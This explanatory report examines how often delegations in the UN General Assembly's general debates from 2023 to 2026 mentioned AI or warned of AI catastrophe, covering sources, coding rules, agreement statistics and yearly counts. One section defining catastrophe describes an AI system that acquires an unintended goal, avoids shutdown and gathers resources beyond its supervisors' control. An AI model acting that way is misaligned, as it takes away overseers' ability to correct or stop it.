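# How often world leaders warned of AI catastrophe in the UN General Assembly's general debates

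## What is the General Assembly's general debate, and who speaks in it?

The general debate is the yearly series of national speeches that opens the main part of a session of the United Nations General Assembly. It takes place at UN headquarters in New York in late September and lasts about six days. The first was in 1946. All 193 member states have a seat in the General Assembly, the UN's main forum, and nearly all of them send a president, prime minister, foreign minister or ambassador to speak. The speeches have long focused on war, development, terrorism, the climate and the UN's own shortcomings, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent subject. When the 2026 debate closed on 28 September, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that AI had moved from the margins of earlier debates to the centre, according to Xinhua's *Asamblea General de la ONU concluye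 debate general* (2026).

Some speakers go further and describe AI as a danger to humanity. How well such a remark reflects a government's view depends on how the debate works and who is speaking.

### Speeches in turn

The general debate is a series of statements, with no discussion after each one. UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, says in *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026) that it is not a debate. A state that objects to something can exercise a right of reply at the end of the day, as Dickinson explains in *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024). So if a president says that AI could end humanity, no other delegation has to respond.

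The UN Secretary-General speaks first, then the president of the Assembly, then Brazil, then the United States as host country. Brazil's place became customary after it volunteered several times in the early years, when nobody else wanted to begin. Dickinson dates the custom to 1955 at the latest, while other accounts date it to 1947. The order of the remaining speakers depends mostly on rank. Al-Monitor (2025) gives the sequence as heads of state, then deputy heads of state and crown princes, then heads of government, then ministers and lower-ranking heads of delegation, with slots in each tier going roughly to whoever asked first. UN staff also consider geographical balance. The speakers on the first two days are therefore mostly presidents and monarchs, and most foreign ministers speak later.

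Three parties that are not member states also speak: the Holy See, the State of Palestine and the European Union. That makes 196 possible delegations. Secretary-General António Guterres and the Assembly's president speak for the institution, not for a government, so they are not counted among the 196. A tally of governments' warnings about AI therefore leaves out Guterres, who has used some of the stronger language heard in the hall. In his 2025 address, he spoke of emerging tools for mass surveillance, mass social control "and even mass destruction", and said that technology must be a servant and not a master, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025).

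Each session has a theme, which leaders often mention briefly, but they are free to speak about other subjects. The 2025 theme marked the UN's eightieth anniversary, and the 2026 theme was "Restoring Trust, Managing Transformation", with a subtitle about a UN that delivers for all. None of the themes from 2024 to 2026 names AI, though "managing transformation" gave speakers an easy way to raise it. Delegations that brought up AI in those years mostly did so on their own countries' initiative.

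The time limit is voluntary too. Organisers ask for 15 minutes and a red light flashes when the time is up, but nobody cuts speakers off, and they rarely keep to the limit (UN News, 2025). Muammar Gaddafi spoke for 100 minutes in 2009. According to UNRIC, Fidel Castro's speech of four and a half hours in 1960, which journalists often cite, was not part of the general debate. Speeches that long are rare, and the average has become much shorter. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) covers more than 7,300 general debate speeches and puts the average at 4,663 words in 1980 and 1,451 in 2014. The 2014 average is about 50 sentences, so one sentence on AI would be about two per cent of a speech that long.

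### Who the "world leaders" are

Press reports usually call the speakers world leaders, though the typical speaker from 1970 to 2014 was a minister or a deputy. Baturo and colleagues found that heads of state or government (presidents, monarchs, prime ministers) made up 39% of speakers on average over that period. Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers made up around 54%, and countries' representatives to the UN the remaining 7%. In the journal version of the same paper, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) use only the sessions from 1994 to 2014, for which the records reliably give the speaker's post, and find that 44% were heads of state or government. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (Gurciullo and Mikhaylov, 2017) gives a figure of 37%.

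That is no longer so. In 2021, during the pandemic, 100 heads of state and 52 heads of government were among the 194 speakers, or 78%, according to Global Issues' *Multilateralism is alive and well* (2021). For 2025, *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU de 2025* (2025), by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, covers 191 speeches and lists the speakers as 81 presidents, 38 prime ministers, six crowned royals and 66 others. Annalena Baerbock, who presided that year, counted 189 member states and 124 heads of state and government in her closing speech (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). By either count, roughly two in three speakers held the top office. The difference between 191 and 189 probably comes from the observers, whom a count of member states leaves out, so any percentage of speeches depends slightly on which list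 is used.

In 2026 the share of speakers who were heads of state or government fell back to 58%, or 113 of 194 delegations, according to Rahman's closing figures as reported by Xinhua. The others were a crown prince, 11 vice-presidents, seven deputy prime ministers, 48 ministers and 14 speakers of other ranks. About four in ten speakers therefore did not lead their countries, so a headline about what "world leaders" said on AI may well be based partly on speeches by foreign ministers and ambassadors.

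A speaker's rank seems to affect the manner of a speech more than its message. In *Delegating Diplomacy*, Baturo and Gray compared permanent representatives, the ambassadors who represent their countries at the UN in New York all year, with politicians who fly in for the week. The ambassadors' speeches were more alike, used more diplomatic vocabulary and were more positive about the UN. For example, the Venezuelan ambassador Jorge Valero's 2010 remarks on cooperation among developing countries scored 16.7 on a readability scale that roughly tracks years of American schooling. President Hugo Chávez's remarks on the same theme a year earlier scored 8.4.

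That pair may exaggerate the difference, since Chávez was not a typical speaker. Across all countries, the gap in readability was about a quarter of a school year, and Baturo and Gray think the two kinds of delegate convey the same priorities in different styles. Still, a politician seems more likely than an ambassador to use a stark phrase about machines and the end of mankind, so a count that depends on such phrases may partly reflect who travelled to New York.

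### How far the speeches show what governments care about

No government publishes a ranked list of the issues it thinks are important, so researchers usually look at votes in the General Assembly instead. Baturo and colleagues argue that votes have two drawbacks for this purpose. States can vote only on what comes up that year, and they vote under pressure from aid donors and from the blocs they belong to. General debate speeches lead to no decision, so governments face less pressure and can choose their subjects freely. The subjects a government raises, and how much of its time it spends on each, are therefore clues to how much they matter to it, apart from the position it takes on them.

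The diplomats whom the researchers interviewed in June 2015 agreed. Finland's deputy representative at the UN called the general debate "the one place where states can speak their mind", and a spokesperson for the German mission called the speeches "the most sovereign thing that a country does as a member of the UN". These are only two diplomats, both from European democracies, and diplomats have some reason to think the speeches important, so the quotations are weaker evidence than the examples. In 2014 Antigua and Barbuda used part of its speech to complain that the United States had not obeyed a World Trade Organization ruling in Antigua's favour, the kind of grievance that a small country struggles to air elsewhere. In 2015 Russia's foreign minister disclosed the planned subjects of his country's address two weeks ahead, which suggests that Russia did not choose them at the last minute.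 The same researchers have since extended their collection of speeches back to 1946. In *Words to unite nations*, Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi (2025) again treat the speeches as a guide to the issues that states consider most important, but add that speakers are also trying to win other states over.

Speeches in the general debate are meant to persuade, so they don't necessarily reveal what a government believes. Baturo and colleagues quote H. G. Nicholas, a scholar of the UN, who observed in 1959 that member states appear in these debates "exclusively in the guise in which they wish to be known". Their example is Barack Obama on Iran. In 2012 he warned that a nuclear-armed Iran could not be contained. In 2013 he spoke of mutual respect and a preference for a peaceful settlement. It later emerged that American and Iranian officials had been holding secret talks, so the change in his words reflected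 a change in tactics. A government that starts or stops warning about AI may likewise be positioning itself for a negotiation.

Much of the audience for these speeches is outside the hall. Baturo and Gray suggest that politicians' plainer language may be meant for voters at home, though they leave the idea for others to test. Crisis Group noted that many leaders in 2025, as usual, focused on national priorities rather than shared ones. A leader who mentions AI can be promoting the country's start-ups or its summit rather than expressing a worry.

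Foreign ministries and missions in New York prepare many of these speeches, and Baturo and Gray cite an observation from 1961 that such professionals tend to resist a style that would appeal to a general audience. A stock phrase about "the risks and opportunities of new technologies" may be there because an official had a paragraph ready. An alarming phrase probably either survived more scrutiny or is there because the leader insisted on it, and it is hard to tell which from the text alone.

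Silence on a topic is the weakest evidence of a government's views. Speeches run to about 50 sentences, so most delegations leave out most of what they care about. Crisis Group found that 151 speakers in 2025 referred to Gaza or Palestine and 106 countries to Ukraine, but only 62 countries to the war in Sudan, which it calls the world's largest humanitarian crisis. That does not mean the other two-thirds of governments have no view on Sudan. Similarly, a speech that omits AI catastrophe does not show that the government dismisses the idea, only that it gave priority to other topics. That is still useful for measuring how often leaders chose to raise the alarm.

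### What "AI catastrophe" means

"AI catastrophe" covers three outcomes: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and mass death on a scale comparable to a great war or pandemic. Humans could lose control if developers train a system and it ends up with a different goal from the one they intended. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, because a system that is switched off cannot achieve anything. If the system is also much more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to correct it, and if it keeps gathering resources and influence, they may never get another chance. In the extreme case, this leads to extinction. Mass death could also happen without a loss of control, because people could use an obedient system to design a pathogen or attack vital infrastructure. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely these outcomes are. Lost jobs, disinformation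 and mass surveillance are serious harms that speakers at the UN often raise, but the term does not cover them.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines, and asked whether people could keep them under control. For decades this worry stayed among specialists and novelists. That changed after OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, heads of government had seen a machine hold a conversation and write a passable speech. Then the people building the systems began to issue warnings. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the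 most eminent researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A prime minister could dismiss a novelist more easily than the people on that list. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met the same three chief executives in Downing Street a few days before the statement, and in July Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. The 2023 general debate opened on 19 September, less than four months after the statement.

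## How are mentions of AI and warnings of AI catastrophe counted?

Several organisations have counted how many speakers mention AI in the general debate, each by its own rule. Nobody appears to have published a count of the speakers who warned of catastrophe across the debates from 2023 to 2026. Warnings are harder to count than mentions because a computer can search a speech for "AI", but someone has to decide whether a sentence about the end of mankind is a warning, a joke or a complaint about other people's warnings. The result also depends on which text of the speech the counter uses and the total the counter divides by.

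### Which text to count

The authoritative text of a speech is the UN's verbatim record of the meeting. UN staff translate every speech into the six official languages, so anyone can search the whole debate in English. But if a president spoke in Arabic or Spanish, an English search matches the translator's wording. The records also take time to appear, so people who want figures quickly use other texts.

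Delegations usually hand in a prepared statement, which omits anything a leader says about AI off script. Summaries are less reliable still, because they can easily leave out a single sentence on AI. The United Nations page for the American speech of 2025, for example, carries only a summary taken from UN press coverage. Even a summary that includes the sentence may not show the speaker's attitude to it. *AI at UNGA78*, a digest of the 2023 debate by Digital Watch, an observatory run by the Diplo foundation, has the entry "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI (UK)". Those are the opening words of the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, but only the full speech can show whether the British minister quoted the statement, endorsed it or did both.

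The UN also publishes machine transcripts through UN Transcripts, a tool still in public preview that runs speech recognition on recordings of the meetings, using both the original sound and the official interpreters' channels. It does not use machine translation, so the English text of a speech given in Portuguese is a computer's transcription of a live interpreter. The UN cautions that names and abbreviations may come out wrong, which could affect "AI", and asks users not to cite the transcripts as authoritative. Diplo's daily reports on the 2025 debate, such as Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, come from the foundation's own AI system working on recordings, and carry a similar caution.

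Studies that cover many years usually use the UN General Debate Corpus, which Baturo and colleagues began. They used the UN's official English version of each speech. Speeches from before 1992 existed only as poor scans of typewritten pages, which the researchers converted with character-recognition software. The complete version by Jankin and colleagues starts in 1946, has over 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, and includes data on the speakers. Anyone can search the corpus by country, topic, word or year on its website, *UN Speeches*.

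The latest years matter most for counting mentions of AI, but one extended version of the corpus includes only 120 of the 195 speeches given in 2023. *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (Grzyb, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) added these to a release that ended in 2022, bringing the total to 10,679 speeches. It also corrected 1,862 country names, which matters for sorting speeches by region.

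A gap of 75 speeches, or 38% of the debate, can badly distort a count of something rare. If two governments warned of extinction in 2023 and the missing speeches were a random selection, there would be about a one in seven chance that both warnings were among them, and a researcher would then report no warnings. A raw count of AI mentions would fall by more than a third, which could make a steep rise since 2022 look modest. Percentages of the 120 remaining speeches would be more reliable, but only if the gap is random, which is doubtful because hard-to-read scans and late uploads probably come from some missions more than others.

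### Ways of finding the passages

The simplest method is a dictionary count, a search for words from a fixed list. It is easy to repeat, but the result depends on the exact search terms and matching rules. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Stanford compilation of statistics on AI, includes a count for Canada's House of Commons by the McKinsey Global Institute, which searched for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning" but not their abbreviations. The same search of UN speeches would miss a speaker who says only "AI". A search for the letters "AI" that doesn't require a whole word would also count "aid", "said" and "Ukraine".

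Searches for "artificial intelligence" can miss speeches that use a different name. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that Donald Trump announced in 2026 that American government documents would replace the term with "Super Intelligence". He also used the old name in that speech, so a search for it would still find the speech, but the same search would miss an American speech that used only the new name. Official totals can also be vague. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports Rahman's figure of 128 delegations that "addressed" AI in 2026, which doesn't show whether one passing mention was enough to count.

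A word list is much worse at finding warnings of AI catastrophe than at finding mentions of AI. "Existential" appears in island states' speeches about rising seas, and "extinction" appears in speeches about wildlife. A leader can also predict the end of mankind without using either word.

A dictionary count treats a speech with one mention of AI like a speech devoted to the subject. Measuring the share of a speech's words that are about AI corrects that. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* put Trump's 2026 speech at 5,230 words. The sentence in which he brought up people who fear that AI will kill everyone has 34 words, or 0.65% of the speech. The same sentence would take up 2.3% of a 1,451-word speech, the average length in 2014, so the measure partly depends on how long a leader talks. It also doesn't measure alarm, since a speech with four paragraphs on a country's AI start-ups scores far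 higher than one with a single sentence on extinction.

Topic models sort a corpus into subjects without a word list. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the older approach, treats each speech as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. BERTopic, which Grzyb and colleagues used, converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups texts with similar numbers, and labels each group with its most distinctive words. With 20 topics, the best BERTopic version scored 0.499 for coherence (whether the words in a topic belong together), against 0.397 for LDA. For diversity (whether the topics differ from one another), BERTopic scored 0.470 and LDA 0.250.

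These results are good for mapping broad subjects. *What Drives the International Development Agenda?* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) had earlier used automated text analysis to identify the main development topics from 1970 to 2016. But Grzyb and colleagues tried at most 50 topics, an average of over 200 speeches per topic, so a handful of warnings would be absorbed into a general topic on technology or weapons.

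Researchers usually clean the texts before giving them to the model, which removes some rare words. Gurciullo and Mikhaylov deleted words that appeared fewer than ten times in the corpus and in fewer than five documents. A rule like this would probably delete "misalignment", the technical term for an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, which appears in Digital Watch's notes on the British speech of 2023. Researchers also tend to delete common words such as "the", and the standard lists of these often include "not". Deleting "not" makes "AI will not destroy humanity" identical to "AI will destroy humanity".

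Human readers can take account of the paragraph around a sentence. Crisis Group's survey of the 2025 debate is a good model of a count with stated categories, though it covered Palestine, Ukraine, Sudan and UN reform and gives no figure for AI. Its analysts went through 191 speeches and recorded whether each raised a subject and how the speaker treated it. Of the 106 countries that mentioned Ukraine, 51 did so without mentioning Russia. On Gaza, 44 countries spoke of genocide. Of the 128 that raised UN reform, 73 named UN80, the Secretary-General's programme of savings and restructuring, and 100 mentioned the Security Council, so at least 45 did both. A count of AI warnings likewise needs to record both whether a speech raises AI and what it says about it.

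Crisis Group also changed one of its categories between years. Its 2025 figure of 151 covers Gaza or Palestine, while its 2024 figure of 146 covers Palestine or Lebanon. Some of the 146 may have mentioned only Lebanon, so the increase for Palestine could be larger than five. The article doesn't explain how the analysts settled doubtful cases, or whether a second person checked the first. *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, deals with that problem by printing the passages under each speaker and issue, so a reader who disagrees with an entry can see what it was based on.

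Readers get tired and can easily miss a one-line warning near the end of a speech. Still, two people could manage 190 speeches, which at the 2014 average length come to about 276,000 words, or roughly 18 hours of reading.

Language models can now do much of this work. The researcher writes a codebook of definitions, rules and examples, and the model applies it to every text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models, the three researchers and a group of crowd workers labelled 100 texts from each study, using the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the same texts as the humans did, and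 clearer instructions raised agreement. The researchers included one task, on climate change as a security threat, because they expected models to find it difficult.

That is encouraging for AI warnings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If 4% of speeches contain a warning, a random sample of 100 would include about four, too few to show how well a model recognises them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first testing a codebook by hand on a small random sample. For warnings, it would make more sense to draw that sample from speeches that mention AI.

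A model's results also depend on how much text it gets. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) used a model to label sentences by American secretaries of state as positive, neutral or negative towards a foreign government, with one target sentence at a time. That works for a sentence about meeting the foreign minister of Brazil, but it would be risky for one about AI killing everyone, which can mean opposite things depending on the sentence before it. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) covers 1,138 general debate speeches from 2002 to 2007, but after a topic model had sorted them, the language model answered questions on only the 200 that best matched the chosen topics. A speech with one sentence on AI, however alarming, could easily be left out of such a selection.

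*Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) applied a customised model to 63 UN policy documents and press releases, not general debate speeches, and obtained over 700 labels. It required a direct quotation for each label. That rule is worth copying because anyone can check a quotation against the official record, while a bare "yes" from a model gives them nothing to check.

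### A rule for what counts as a warning

Whoever does the reading, human or machine, needs a rule. The one below separates strict warnings, broad warnings and dismissive mentions.

1. Take one speech by one delegation as the unit, and use the official record where it exists. A speech with three warnings counts once.
2. Look for any reference to AI, under any name. If there is none, stop.
3. Read the whole passage and ask whose claim it is. If the speaker brings up AI catastrophe in order to reject it or play it down, code a dismissive mention. If the speaker cites scientists' fears and agrees with them, treat the claim as the speaker's own.
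4. If the speaker says in his or her own voice that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control for good, code a strict warning.
5. If the speaker says that AI threatens humanity or could cause mass death, with or without explaining how, code a broad warning. Every strict warning is also a broad one.
6. Otherwise code the speech by its other frames, such as development, security, rights or governance. Put doubtful passages on a separate list with the exact words.

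Under step 3, Trump's 2026 speech counts as a dismissive mention. He told the Assembly that the people who had predicted death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He conceded that the technology brings challenges, but he attributed the claim about mass death to people he was mocking. A search for "kill us all" would have miscounted his speech as a warning.

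Saint Vincent and the Grenadines is a less clear case. Digital Watch summarises one point in the 2023 speech of its prime minister, Ralph Gonsalves, as the level of risk from human-induced disasters, including climate change and AI. Listing AI alongside climate change suggests a very large disaster, but "disaster" can also describe a flood that kills a hundred people, and the summary contains no claim about humanity as a whole. Because the passage is doubtful, a minimum count leaves it out, but an upper estimate can include it.

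A demand to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, falls under security. In 2023 Antigua and Barbuda supported a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, and the Holy See wanted a moratorium. A government can take that position because it thinks a person should make the decision to kill, without believing that humanity is in danger. The distinction greatly affects the totals, since Digital Watch lists eight delegations that raised such weapons in 2023. If a speaker adds that these weapons could wipe out humanity, that claim counts as a broad warning.

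### Testing a count

Suppose a debate has 190 speeches, and careful readers go through them all and find eight true warnings. A keyword search flags 12 speeches. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | True warnings | Other speeches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 176 | 178 |
| Total | 8 | 182 | 190 |

Precision is the share of flagged speeches that are warnings, in this case 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of true warnings that the search found, 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the researcher publishes the raw total of 12, it overstates the true number, 8, by 50%. If the researcher reads the 12 speeches and removes the false hits, the published total is 6, which is a minimum because the search may have missed some warnings.

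The search correctly classifies 182 of the 190 speeches, or 95.8%. Marking every speech as having no warning would also be correct for 182 of them, because only eight contain one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the search finds those eight.

Checking a sample of the speeches that the search did not flag doesn't help much either. If the researcher reads 50 of the 178, there is a 52% chance that the sample includes neither of the two missed warnings, in which case the researcher would wrongly conclude that the search had found every warning. Reading every speech that mentions AI is safer.

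The same problem affects agreement between two coders. Suppose that each flags eight speeches, and that they flag the same five. They also agree that 179 speeches contain no warning, so they agree on 184 of 190, or 96.8%. Yet they agree on only five of the 11 speeches that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes account of this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

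κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Here P is the observed agreement, 0.968, and E is the agreement expected if each coder flagged eight speeches at random. The chance that both would flag a given speech is (8/190)², or 0.002, and the chance that neither would is (182/190)², or 0.918. The unrounded sum, E, is 0.919. This gives a κ of about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the subject came up in half of all speeches, the same 96.8% agreement would give a κ of 0.94. If one coder flagged eight speeches and the other flagged none, they would still agree on 95.8% of speeches, but κ would be 0.

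Nakamura and colleagues use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two coders. Any such measure is unstable with so few warnings. If the two coders had matched on six speeches instead of five, κ would have risen from 0.61 to 0.74. A published list of the quotations is therefore at least as useful as the statistic.

### What to divide by

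Even a correct count of eight warnings can give different rates, depending on what it is divided by. Dividing by either the 189 member states that UN News reported for 2025 or Crisis Group's 191 speeches gives 4.2%, which shows how common the warnings are among governments overall. If only 80 speeches mentioned AI, dividing by those gives 10%, the rate among governments that talk about AI.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose speeches that warn of AI catastrophe double from four to eight over a few years, while speeches that mention AI triple from 40 to 120. With 190 speeches each year, the warning rate across all speeches rises from 2.1% to 4.2%, but the rate among speeches that mention AI falls from 10% to 6.7%. A journalist could truthfully write that warnings had doubled or that the conversation about AI had become calmer.

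The count and the total also have to cover the same speakers. Digital Watch's 2023 digest draws on 39 statements, of which 36 are by member states and the others are by the Secretary-General, the European Union and the Holy See. A tally of delegations should include the EU and the Holy See, and a tally of member states should leave them out of both the count and the total.

Leaving out Guterres, who speaks for the UN, affects the count of warnings more than the count of AI mentions. He told the Assembly in 2023 that generative AI might lead "into more danger than we can control", and Qazinform lists runaway AI among the dangers he has called existential. Including his speech would change eight warnings in 190 speeches to nine in 191, raising the rate from 4.2% to 4.7%. It could also add a warning to a year in which no government gave one.

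## How many delegations mentioned AI, year by year?

About two in three delegations mentioned AI in the 2026 general debate, compared with about one in five in 2023 and almost none in 2017. No organisation appears to have counted every year by the same rule, so the table below combines figures from UN officials with lists of names from Digital Watch. The table gives minimums for 2024 and 2025, which have no published totals. The 2024 minimum is the number of delegations that Digital Watch Observatory's *79th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 79)* (2024) clearly connects with AI. The 2025 minimum is much weaker because it is based on reports about parts of the debate.

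| Year | Delegations that mentioned AI | Out of | Share | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 196 at most | 1.0% | Guterres, in his 2023 address, without names |
| 2022 | 5 | 196 at most | 2.6% | Rahman, in his 2026 closing remarks, without names |
| 2023 | 38 | 195 | 19.5% | Digital Watch, with a list of names |
| 2023 | at least 39 | 195 | 20.0% | Own minimum count from three lists of names |
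| 2024 | at least 39 | 196 at most | 19.9% | Own minimum count from Digital Watch Observatory's summary |
| 2025 | at least 15 | 191 | 7.9% | Own minimum count from Digital Watch's reports on parts of the debate; Crisis Group counted the speeches |
| 2026 | 128 | 194 | 66.0% | Rahman, in his closing remarks, without names |

The 2023 count here is 38, one fewer than Digital Watch's total of 39 speeches, because that total includes Guterres, who does not represent a delegation. For years without a reliable number of speakers, the table divides by 196, the maximum possible, so those shares are, if anything, slightly too low.

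### The early figures

Guterres told the Assembly in 2023 that when he brought up AI there in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. An Associated Press report, *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* (Peltz, 2023), gives three speakers for 2017, which matches if Guterres is included. Peltz may well have taken the number from his speech, so the match is weak confirmation.

The 2022 figure is harder to judge. In September 2026 Rahman said that only five delegations had raised AI in 2022, according to allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article. The article doesn't name the five or explain how they were counted, and nobody else seems to have published a list. A researcher could check the claim fairly quickly using the 2022 speeches in the UN General Debate Corpus.

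A low number for 2022 is plausible, since that year's debate ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) also describes a sharp rise in AI coverage from 2022 to 2023 and attributes it mainly to ChatGPT. But a president who wants to show how fast a subject has grown has some reason to prefer a low starting number. If 15 delegations had raised AI in 2022, the rise to 2023 would have been less than threefold instead of nearly eightfold. That would make the 2023 increase less dramatic but hardly affect the comparison with 2026.

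### Three lists for 2023

Digital Watch named the speakers it counted for 2023, the only year whose total outsiders can check speaker by speaker. Three of the names look doubtful because the digest mentions Austria, New Zealand and Antigua and Barbuda only in connection with autonomous weapons, and a speaker can ask for limits on those without mentioning AI. Excluding these three and Guterres leaves 35 delegations.

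The list also has gaps, even though specialists in digital diplomacy compiled it. One reader of the 2023 speeches transcribed the passages on AI and put them online. That collection covers 24 delegations, again not counting Guterres, and 22 of them are among Digital Watch's 35. The other two are Indonesia and China. China is one of the two leading countries in AI, and its vice-president, Han Zheng, wanted the UN to be the main channel for agreeing on rules for the technology.

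Two overlapping lists make it possible to estimate how many speeches both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The reader's collection has 22 of the 35 names on Digital Watch's list, or 63%. If it caught 63% of all the speeches that mentioned AI, then its 24 names are 63% of the true total:

total ≈ (first list × second list) / overlap = (35 × 24) / 22 ≈ 38

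Together, the two lists have 37 different names, so the formula implies that they missed only one delegation. Keeping the three doubtful names would raise the estimated total from 38 to 41.

The method assumes that the compilers worked independently and that every speech was equally easy to catch. They probably did work independently, because anyone copying from Digital Watch would hardly have left out Argentina, Germany, India and Japan. But some speeches were much easier to catch than others. No compiler could have missed the speech by Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, which was mostly about AI, but both could easily have missed a single clause in a speech about debt or fisheries. When two lists include the same obvious speeches and omit the same obscure ones, they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

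The estimate of 38 delegations was too low. Peltz mentions speakers from Namibia and East Timor who brought up AI, and neither country is on either list. Adding them brings the total to 39.

Peltz's article can serve as a third list. It names 11 delegations that raised AI, nine of which are on Digital Watch's list and six in the reader's collection. The same formula gives an estimated total of 43 using Digital Watch's list and 44 using the reader's collection. Eleven is a small sample, and Peltz seems to have picked some of the delegations to show geographical range. That selection helps here because it brings in countries whose remarks got little attention elsewhere. The true total for 2023 was probably in the low or middle forties, or about 22% of the speeches.

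Peltz also wrote that "more than 20" speakers had raised AI. The article appeared on 25 September, with a day of speeches left, so this partial count doesn't contradict the others.

The total number of speeches is also uncertain. The corpus researchers put it at 195 for 2023, but the UN's communications department used AI that year to analyze speeches by 178 leaders and ministers, according to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023). Digital Watch's 38 delegations are 19.5% of 195 and 21.3% of 178. AI was not among the three most widely shared concerns in the department's analysis, which were climate, development and peace.

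### 2024 and 2025, the years without a total

Nobody seems to have published a total for 2024. The Assembly's president that year showed less interest in AI than Rahman did two years later. Surasky (2024) pointed out that the president spoke at the opening directly after Guterres, who had called AI an existential threat, and did not mention AI. IISD's *UNGA High-level Week Ends with Call for Unity and Shared Responsibility* (2024) summarizes his closing remarks as covering climate, poverty, gender inequality, the financial system and the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting held just before the debate.

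The best source for 2024 is therefore Digital Watch Observatory's summary, which sorts the remarks by subject and puts the country's name in brackets after each one. It clearly connects 39 delegations with AI, including the European Union and the Holy See. Another five are doubtful:

- Ireland's remark was about autonomous weapons.
- Israel appears in a line about AI cooperation with Saudi Arabia, which doesn't make clear who was speaking.
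- Burundi and Guinea appear after a general point about fair access to new technologies.
- Syria appears as condemning the misuse of AI. But in the report on the day itself, Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA79*, Syria condemned the misuse of "modern technologies". Whoever condensed the text probably turned one into the other.

Counting all five would raise the minimum from 39 to 44.

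Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations* (2024) names 12 delegations that raised AI in the 2024 debate, and Surasky discusses the speeches of the United States, China and the European Union. All of them are among the 39. This is a fairly weak check, though, because both writers chose speakers who had said something substantial about AI. If the 2024 summary included nine of every 11 speeches that mentioned AI, the same share of Peltz's names that Digital Watch's list included in 2023, the true number was about 48.

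That is slightly above the estimate for 2023, but the difference is too small to show that mentions rose. Digital Watch also changed its method. Its experts worked alongside an AI system in 2023, people wrote the summary in 2024, and the AI system produced the daily reports in 2025.

The evidence for 2025 is thinner still. IANS's *UN General Assembly concludes General Debate* reports Baerbock's count of 189 member states in her closing remarks but gives no figure for AI. Digital Watch's report on the third day names 29 delegations that referred to technology, of which 13 referred to AI. Its report on the fourth day adds Côte d'Ivoire, which listed the regulation of AI among the problems that states must solve together. Digital Watch also reports that Timor-Leste raised AI later in the week, which brings the minimum to 15. Those 15 include the European Union, which is not a member state, so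 the table divides by Crisis Group's 191 speeches rather than Baerbock's 189 member states.

Fifteen is certainly far too low for 2025. Thirteen delegations mentioned AI on the third day alone. If that day was typical, about 78 did so over the six-day debate, or 41% of speeches. It may not have been typical, since speakers' rank affects which day they speak. The sample is also small, at about 32 speeches, so even if the UN had drawn the order of speakers by lot, the total for 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 105. Mentions in 2025 probably fell between the levels of 2024 and 2026, but finding out where would require going through the speeches.

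### Conflicting figures for 2026

Rahman said on 28 September 2026 that 128 delegations had addressed AI. Many publications have repeated the number, including *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (Xinhua, 2026) and *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026), which links to the UN News article. They all took it from the same speech, so together they provide only one count. Rahman's office does not appear to have published its counting rule or a list of the delegations.

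The Turkish outlet Anews (2026) has different figures. Melissa Summer, Rahman's spokesperson, told reporters on a Tuesday, probably the day after his speech, that "more than 60%" of speakers had mentioned AI. She described the numbers as preliminary. The same article cites an unattributed analysis that found 122 countries had mentioned AI. Since 122 out of 194 is 62.9%, Summer's percentage may come from that analysis, or she may have been rounding down from 66%.

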